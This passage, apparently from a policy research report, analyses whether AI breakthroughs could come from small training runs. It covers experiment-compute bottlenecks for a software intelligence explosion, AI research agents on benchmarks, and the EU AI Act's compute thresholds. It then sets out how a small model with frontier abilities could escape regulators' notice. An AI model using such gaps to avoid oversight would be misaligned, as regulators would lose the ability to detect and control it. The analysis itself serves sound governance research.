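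Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they do the same calculation in a more efficient way. These can still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. (Somebody training a small model on a few chips has little use for it.)

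The compute used for innovations that did need training runs grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the capacity of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. The price of a given level of chip performance fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. But if frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2020, the typical innovation needed less and less compute relative to a frontier run. Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP per innovation by 2028. At HRM-Text's cost per operation, that would be around $1.5 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but very affordable for a start-up.

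Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the inventors built on, later tests at large scale, and whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. There could be many failed experiments, but a thousand of them, each as big as the transformer experiments, would add up to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of GPT-3's training run. Researchers who expect a cap on compute might also use less of it, in which case the published totals overstate what they need.

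A more serious problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. Half the innovations could account for much more or much less than half the progress, and he suggests measuring this in future work. "Much less" is hard to defend because the half that needed little compute includes the transformer.

### Why small tests mislead

Small experiments are useful only if the experimenter can tell good methods from bad ones. Suppose a new method has a steeper scaling curve than the old one, with the same exponents as in the earlier example (a/b = 0.75), but the curves cross at 10^20 FLOP. The new method can then match a 10^26-FLOP run of the old one with 1/32 of the compute. But a researcher who tests it against a 10^19-FLOP run will find that it needs 1.8 times as much compute, and may well discard it.

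Magic found that many tricks that help tiny models fail in big ones. A small laboratory can partly guard against this by training models at several sizes and comparing how performance changes with size, rather than comparing single results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size in models of at most 29 million parameters. Extrapolating such a trend is risky, but a researcher can use it to decide which idea deserves a larger test.

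An algorithm that produces broad abilities with 10^22 FLOP can be confirmed with a run of that size, so this difficulty matters less for small models. The search needs large compute only if it takes a huge number of attempts. A thousand attempts at Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would use as much compute as training GPT-4. A well-funded company could do that, though a hobbyist could not come close, and most failures would probably be clear long before a full run ended. Greenblatt's objection still applies, however, because if the first version were very inefficient, only a large company would have enough compute to see its promise.

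Eight H100s running for a year do about 10^23 FLOP, enough for a hundred training runs the size of HRM-Text's, at a cost of roughly $140,000. A small group can therefore afford to look for such an algorithm. The group may not have good enough ideas, but AI researchers could help with that.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

If AI systems can improve AI algorithms, the improved systems might do the next round of research faster, and this cycle could repeat without any new chips. People call this a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that research needs experiments, which need compute, so even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

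Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one is of limited use without the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. In a bakery with one oven, extra bakers can prepare the dough faster and burn fewer loaves, but past some point they have nothing to do. In AI research, careful thought can replace some of the experiments that use compute, because researchers can pick better ones and stop bad ones early, but people disagree about how far this can go.

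Tom Davidson gives a mathematical version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

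| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. With that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold, and the speedup would shrink as good ideas became harder to find.

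Davidson doesn't believe this, because the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and the argument extrapolates them over many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly matter early on but could matter a lot later. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40%.

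Frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. Davidson gives this as a reply to the objection that only experiments close to frontier size count and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those, and it is a good reply. Josephson suspects that mid-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of H100s, have been making up for the shortage. A hundred H100s do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a week, which is small for a leading company and slightly more than Byrnes's guess for a human-level system.

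Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' spending to study whether compute can substitute for researchers. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by shifting strongly towards compute, the two are probably substitutes. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

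When compute was counted in raw operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking was 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. When compute was counted in frontier-sized experiments, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that they can't replace each other at all. The results differ because each operation became cheaper while each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

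Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points and no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, but the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of changing that number. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Their work is still useful because it isolates the disagreement, which is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a shortage of compute needn't stop them.

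*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still left the question of whether compute for experiments would be a bottleneck to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists compute for running the AI systems that do the research, and for training their successors, as other possible bottlenecks.

### AI researchers in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had become good at getting results from small experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training text or pretraining a language model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, about an eighteenth of the chip time used to train HRM-Text.

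Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), typically reaching a comparable score in less than half the chip time. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

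The models' final results improved much more slowly. If we ignore how long they took, their scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This trend is more relevant to breakthroughs, which require finding a better solution, not just reaching a known kind of solution sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most of the better ones combined or modified published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs also contained none. The human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either.

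The tasks are also easier than real research. They come with a quick, reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half or more, though with so few tasks this could be chance. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Guessing would match the choices of experienced researchers 50% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

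A group with eight chips can now spend a few hundred dollars to use an AI agent that outperforms most specialists on small research tasks. This helps small developers by reducing the amount of compute a discovery takes, but it doesn't put them ahead of large companies, which can run thousands of these agents.

So far, the effect on the frontier is unclear. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with people still involved in the parts that AI had begun to automate. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

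The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work just to maintain the old pace of progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer work, and an interview is less rigorous evidence than a safety assessment. The October finding is better evidence of how much AI had sped up research by then. It can't distinguish a shortage of compute from a shortage of good AI researchers, because either would produce the same result.

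### What each side would expect next

If experiments are the bottleneck, models should keep getting better at tests like TasteVal while the pace of frontier progress still follows the supply of chips. Most methods discovered on one H100 should work less well at a thousand times the scale. If compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress should slow soon afterwards, however many AI researchers were available.

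If Davidson's side is right, companies should base important decisions on smaller and smaller experiments, and progress should outpace growth in compute. Final scores on TasteVal should also start to accelerate, as the efficiency scores did. It would be strong evidence for this view if a laboratory's algorithms improved several times faster than before during a year in which its chip supply stayed the same.

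Byrnes's view is harder to test in advance. He expects people to make the discovery, so his view doesn't depend on TasteVal scores rising or Google's research speeding up. If Greenblatt is right, a large company should first publish or deploy an inefficient version that does something impressive, whereas on Byrnes's view there may be very little to see until somebody trains a working system on a few chips.

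## How the law uses scale to define general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, and stricter rules for those models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones and others with a similar impact. The Act defines both groups by what the models can do, but the European Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, relies mostly on training compute to identify them. If a small company found an algorithm that produced broad abilities with 10^22 FLOP, its legal duties in the EU would depend partly on how officials interpreted that amount of compute.

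### A definition without a size

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the definition's elements, none of which is a number of parameters or an amount of compute. Article 3(63) does mention training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, but the word "including" introduces this example, so a model trained in some other way can also qualify.

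The AI Act links size to generality in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain it and guide its interpretation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, quotes recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, "should be considered to display significant generality". The recital doesn't specify how much data is large, and it doesn't imply that a model with fewer parameters can't be general. The Commission adds that a model can be general even if it handles only text, or if its developer has made it particularly good at one task.

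According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model meets the definition must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can usually skip the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

### Where 10^23 comes from

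Developers need a way to tell whether these rules apply to them. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list the tasks a general model must be able to do. In its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), it also rejected benchmarks as "still too immature" to classify models reliably. It wanted a measure that even a small developer could check easily, and training compute combines the two quantities in recital 98, parameters and data, into a single number.

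The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), sets an "indicative criterion". A model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Code counts as text, and speech counts as language. The Commission chose language because no other kind of output lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to the same degree.

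The figure of 10^23 is recital 98 converted into FLOP. The Commission looked at models with roughly a billion parameters and asked how much compute their developers had typically used. By the usual rule, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or 17 trillion tokens, so that is roughly what "a large amount of data" has come to mean. The draft's figure of 10^22 implied 1.7 trillion.

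| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Example models | four, using 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | eight, using 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Outputs that count | text or images | language, or images or video from text |
| Above the threshold | presumed general, unless there is evidence to the contrary | probably general |
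| Below the threshold | presumed not general, unless there is evidence to the contrary | probably not general |

The threshold rose because the Commission changed its examples. The draft's four examples included two language models with 1 billion and 1.1 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP respectively. The Commission later decided that several of the draft's examples were unrepresentative because academic groups or nonprofits had trained them purely for research. It dropped these two language models and added six other examples. The geometric mean of the examples' training compute rose nearly sevenfold, from about 2.7 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the tenfold rise in the threshold.

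The research models were dropped because of who had trained them and why, which has no bearing on how general they were. Commercial developers train small models on enormous amounts of text to save on running costs. One of the eight final examples has only 600 million parameters, too few to meet the size criterion in recital 98, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The 10^23 FLOP threshold therefore reflects how companies trained small models in 2025, not the least compute that can produce a general model. A better training method could make that minimum much lower without changing what "general" means.

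The criterion covers many models. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### When the number and the definition disagree

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, the definition of general-purpose AI takes precedence over the threshold, at least on paper. A model above the threshold isn't general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality, and a model below it is general-purpose if it exceptionally displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

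The Commission's examples of exceptions are all large, narrow models, such as those trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, sharpen images or write songs. It gives no example of a small model that counts as general. The closest is a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which the Commission places outside the rules after specifying that it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. The draft had a similar example, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP, but didn't specify what it could do. The final version therefore implicitly leaves room for a capable model trained with 10^22 FLOP to count as general.

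The European Commission's shorter texts could easily mislead a developer. Its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) presents the criterion as if it were the definition and leaves out the exceptions. The FAQ is more careful, calling the criterion "not an absolute rule" and noting that models below the threshold may still qualify. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and the final text, highlights the change from a "rebuttable presumption" to an "indicative criterion". The softer wording makes it easier to argue that a small model is general, because the guidelines no longer presume the opposite.

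None of these documents is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

### Counting the compute

An annex to the guidelines explains which compute counts toward each threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has reached that level, the developer must use a cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

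The two counts treat synthetic data differently. Suppose a developer has another model write 100 answers, keeps the best ten for training and doesn't publish them. The cumulative total includes the compute used to write all 100. The ordinary count, read literally, includes none of it, because writing an answer doesn't update the new model's parameters.

Even the cumulative total leaves out several things that matter for small models:

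- writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the teacher models used in distillation
- exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if the developer discards the results
- testing the finished model.

The draft was stricter about synthetic data, asking developers to reasonably estimate the compute used to generate it even if they had obtained the data from somebody else. The European Commission said it exempted public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from text that people wrote.

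These rules make sense for measuring a single training run, but they can greatly understate the compute used to develop a model. A company could use 10^26 FLOP on experiments, discover an excellent algorithm, train the final model with 10^22 FLOP and correctly report 10^22. The rules can also understate the compute behind a small model that gained most of its abilities from training on a frontier model's answers.

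A small model that a company distils from its own frontier model might inherit the larger model's legal status. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the question, and they exempt the larger model's training compute even if the two count as the same model.

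Developers can estimate compute from the hardware they used:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed and U is the share of that speed actually achieved. For HRM-Text, with 16 H100s running for 46 hours at about 40% of their top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, this gives

16 × 165,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.05 × 10^21 FLOP

which agrees with the figure from its architecture. For a recurrent-depth model like this one, the simpler rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives too low a figure, 3.6 × 10^20. The Commission recommends that rule only for some large transformers that use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, a developer has to work out the number of operations in each pass. Any method is acceptable if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

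### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

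A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before training begins. The developer may then use test results or forecasts to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk.

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission has stated that the standard isn't a fixed level of capability, so a small model that matches the best models of three years ago doesn't have high-impact capabilities. The stricter rules would apply to a small model only if it matched or surpassed the best current models.

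The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include test results, the number of users and access to tools. This power covers only general-purpose models. A small model that outperformed every frontier system at one dangerous task but could do little else would fall outside both categories, although the Act's separate rules for AI systems might apply to products built on it.

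### Three cases

The small models discussed so far, and the one Byrnes expects, would fare very differently under these rules.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What the number indicates | What the definition suggests | Who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | about 10^21 | not general-purpose | arguably general-purpose | its developer, Sapient |
| A language model trained with half of GPT-3's compute | about 1.5 × 10^23 | general-purpose, without systemic risk | the same, if it can do a wide range of tasks | its developer |
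| A hypothetical model with frontier abilities | 10^22 | not general-purpose | general-purpose, with systemic risk | its developer, the AI Office or the scientific panel |

HRM-Text used about a hundredth of the compute in the Commission's criterion, and it would have been below the draft threshold too. Generating its synthetic maths and reasoning data took perhaps 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and adding that would still leave it below 10^22. The exemption for compute used to train teacher models makes a much bigger difference. Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote some of the data, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Counting that would put HRM-Text, which cost $1,472, over the threshold for systemic risk.

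Whether HRM-Text is general under Article 3(63) is a close question. Llama 3.2 3B was trained with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to meet the compute part of the criterion, yet HRM-Text scored higher on MMLU, MATH and HellaSwag. It would be odd to classify Llama 3.2 3B as general but not HRM-Text. But HRM-Text's training data resembled its tests, and its developers haven't published results for programming or translation.

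Recital 98 also leaves it unclear whether HRM-Text counts as general-purpose. The model has the necessary billion parameters, but it was trained on 40 billion unique tokens, over 400 times fewer than the 17 trillion implied by the Commission's threshold. It also learned from questions paired with answers, which is closer to ordinary supervised training than to self-supervision. The published results are reasonable grounds for considering HRM-Text general, and tests on a broader range of tasks could confirm or refute that.

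If Sapient supplies the model commercially in the EU, even as a free download, it has to make this judgement itself. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models don't have to notify anyone, and the criterion gives Sapient little reason to investigate further. The AI Office could ask for information, and a company that builds on the model could complain, but both would first have to suspect that the model was general-purpose. For a model like HRM-Text, a mistake would probably do little harm, since the obligations involved are mostly about documentation and copyright.

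In the second case, a language model trained with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP is above the threshold, and would be even if the true figure were 30% lower. Its developer should treat it as general-purpose unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Magic's first large run was about this size, and it matched the loss of a leading open model. Because Magic concentrated on code, its model might have qualified for an exception under the draft guidelines, where the Commission gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow. The final guidelines omit that example, and Magic's training data also included research papers, so its model would probably count as general-purpose.

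For Magic, the compute figure and the definition lead to the same result, but the compute figure doesn't measure how good the model is. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, used almost the same amount of compute. Both developers have to recognise that the rules apply and prepare the documents. Neither has to notify the Commission, because each model used about 1/67 of 10^25 FLOP.

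A mistake could be serious only in the third case. At HRM-Text's cost per operation, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $15,000. Under paragraph 20, a model with the full range of frontier abilities would clearly be general-purpose. It would also have high-impact capabilities despite falling below 10^25 FLOP, because that threshold is only one way to establish them. According to the guidelines, a model has systemic risk from the moment it meets the capability condition, so the developer would immediately have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it.

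But the developer wouldn't have to tell anyone. Under the current rules, developers must give notice only if a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or if somebody uses enough compute to modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could add other triggers, such as benchmark scores, but only by adopting a further legal act. Until then, it would be up to the developer to discover how capable its model was and realise that the stricter rules applied despite the low compute.

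A developer that did little testing might not discover this for some time. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these decisions. She mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams might learn a lot about GPT-6 Astra's successor, but they would not be present if a start-up trained the model on ten chips.

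If the developer stayed silent, the AI Office or the scientific panel would have to notice the model from its public results, its users or a complaint. The Commission could then evaluate and designate the model, and ultimately have it recalled from the market. But if the developer had already published the parameters, a recall could not retrieve the copies people had downloaded. The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that the required safety measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release.

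### What has changed since July 2025

The definition, both thresholds and the power to designate have not changed since the guidelines came out. The European Commission's page for the guidelines lists only the July 2025 version, and its FAQ gives the same criterion and exceptions.

The main legal change is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but it does not change Article 3(63), the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55, or the criteria in Annex XIII. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendments don't suspend or postpone the obligations for general-purpose models.

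The amendments make the definition matter more. If a company builds a product, such as a chatbot, on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office usually supervises both the product and the model. The new regulation extends this to products from other companies in the same group, and lets the AI Office inspect the premises of the companies that make these products. So whether a small model counts as general-purpose can determine who supervises the products built on it, the EU's AI Office or a national authority.

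The obligations had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, the date reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

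The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, which it can do without a new law. Most of the pressure so far has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, experts and governments had called for an update and tens of models were about to pass the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

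A higher compute threshold would put fewer large models under the stricter rules, but it would not help identify a small model with frontier abilities. Clearer criteria based on capabilities could help identify such a model. But the Commission's internal priorities for 2026, as summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), included a review of the compute threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

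## Whether compute should remain the test

When governments began writing training compute into law in 2023, hardly anyone had studied whether it was a good way to identify dangerous models. Two papers from 2024 reached nearly opposite conclusions on this. One favours compute thresholds, but its case for them depends on the link between compute and ability changing slowly, and a breakthrough in small models would make that assumption false.

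### The argument for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute the best measure available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. More training compute usually gives a lower loss, a lower loss usually gives a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Each of these relationships is loose, so the paper also calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

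Compute's advantages as a test are mostly practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Developers can't easily lower it without making the model worse. Compute also tracks cost. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critical primer from the AI company Cohere, acknowledges that outsiders can verify compute and often know it early.

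Heim and Koessler argue that a model that crosses the compute threshold should trigger a notice to the regulator and a round of testing, and that the test results, rather than the threshold, should determine which safeguards are necessary. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment.

If a compute filter flags a large model that turns out to be harmless, the tests clear it and the developer has lost some time and money, but a dangerous small model never reaches the tests. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other laws, but their main reply is that the relationship between compute and risk will probably change gradually. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a longer legal analysis that Heim later co-wrote, adds that more capable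 models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. That is a good reason to watch the largest training runs, provided the small-first claim is false.

### The argument against

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds then in force were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker, who led research at Cohere at the time, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

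She also points out that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. This example is weaker than it looks, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule, training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about 5 times as much compute, so a law that counted parameters would have been much further off than one that counted FLOP.

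Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. Nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, so no evidence favours 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Developers can also improve a model a great deal after training, for example by letting it reason for longer. Both papers cite an estimate that such improvements can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker takes this as a reason to distrust the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the gain is too small to move a model ahead by several generations, and suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

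Her most important argument about small models is that a new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant. She expects the next big gain in efficiency to need an entirely different design, because today's networks use most of their extra capacity to learn rare facts, and do it badly. She would still have regulators consider compute, but as one of several measures in an index of risk, and would give extra scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10% of models. A relative test like this never goes out of date, but it requires measuring every model, including obscure ones.

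### What each has written since

Heim's position has moved some way towards Hooker's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre, accepts that the correlation between pretraining compute and ability has weakened. Heim and his co-authors no longer recommend using a threshold to track a fixed level of ability. They think regulators should instead use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which in their view means raising the EU's threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also count post-training compute, which Heim and Koessler had wanted to leave out because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. By 2025, post-training accounted for roughly 20% of the compute DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

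Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* extends her criticism from law to the whole strategy of building larger models. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), an account of that essay, emphasises her point that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not what a model can do.

Events have supported her argument about the law more than her argument about scaling. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. This training had added a lot of ability for little compute, so Epoch warned that a future model could far exceed the abilities a threshold was meant to catch while using a fraction of the compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) made the same criticism of nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft.

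American laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If regulators count compute the way Anthropic's Sam McCandlish did, some of the leading Claude models of 2026 fall below it.

But the largest training runs are still growing, and the small recurrent models are far behind the frontier. Compute still identifies the right companies fairly well, though it has become much less reliable for identifying the right models.

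### Slow drift and sudden failure

A threshold can fail in two quite different ways. The first is drift. If better methods cut the compute that an ability requires by a factor of g every year, then after t years it requires

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

With g = 3, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^23 after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. A regulator can keep up with this by lowering the threshold from time to time. How far it falls behind depends on how long it waits:

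| Time between adjustments | Threshold too high by, if requirements fall 3-fold a year | Threshold too high by, if they fall 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 20 times |
| 18 months | 5 times | 89 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 8,000 times |

The twentyfold rate is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's central estimate for known abilities, and it may well be too high. At a threefold rate, the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend would be more than enough. A legislature that needs three years to amend a law would be too slow at either rate.

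Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading models has to rise at the same rate, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall to a third of its level each year. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, they would be 225 times apart after two years, at 2.5 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler anticipated this problem and add that efficiency gains set only the fastest pace at which a threshold might have to fall. If society learns to defend itself against an ability, for instance by using AI to fix security flaws, regulators have less need to keep lowering the threshold to cover smaller models with that ability.

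A compute threshold could also fail because of a sudden breakthrough. If a new algorithm needed only 10^22 FLOP for what used to take 10^25, the threshold would immediately be a thousand times too high. A review every six months may come too late, because the first such model could already be in use. Regulators would get a warning only if early versions of the algorithm were inefficient. If they are, as Greenblatt expects, a large company would probably train the first one, in a run large enough that it had to notify regulators. If Byrnes is right and the early versions are already efficient, there may be no such run.

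### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

The simplest remedy for drift is a threshold that falls automatically. It costs regulators little to run, but it covers smaller and smaller developers. If the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for its strictest duties were divided by three each year, it would reach 10^23 in a little over four years. A training run of that size costs about $150,000 at HRM-Text's cost per operation, and over 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025.

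A single schedule for lowering compute thresholds would also fit some scales better than others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. With gains like these, a threshold near the frontier should fall much faster than one for small models. No one has good measurements of either rate.

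A schedule for lowering the threshold helps against a sudden breakthrough only if the threshold has already fallen far enough. To catch a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the threshold has to be at or below 10^22 before anyone trains it, when nearly every model trained with that much compute is harmless. Regulators would have to process notices for $15,000 training runs for years in the hope of finding one that produced a dangerous model.

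### Testing what models can do

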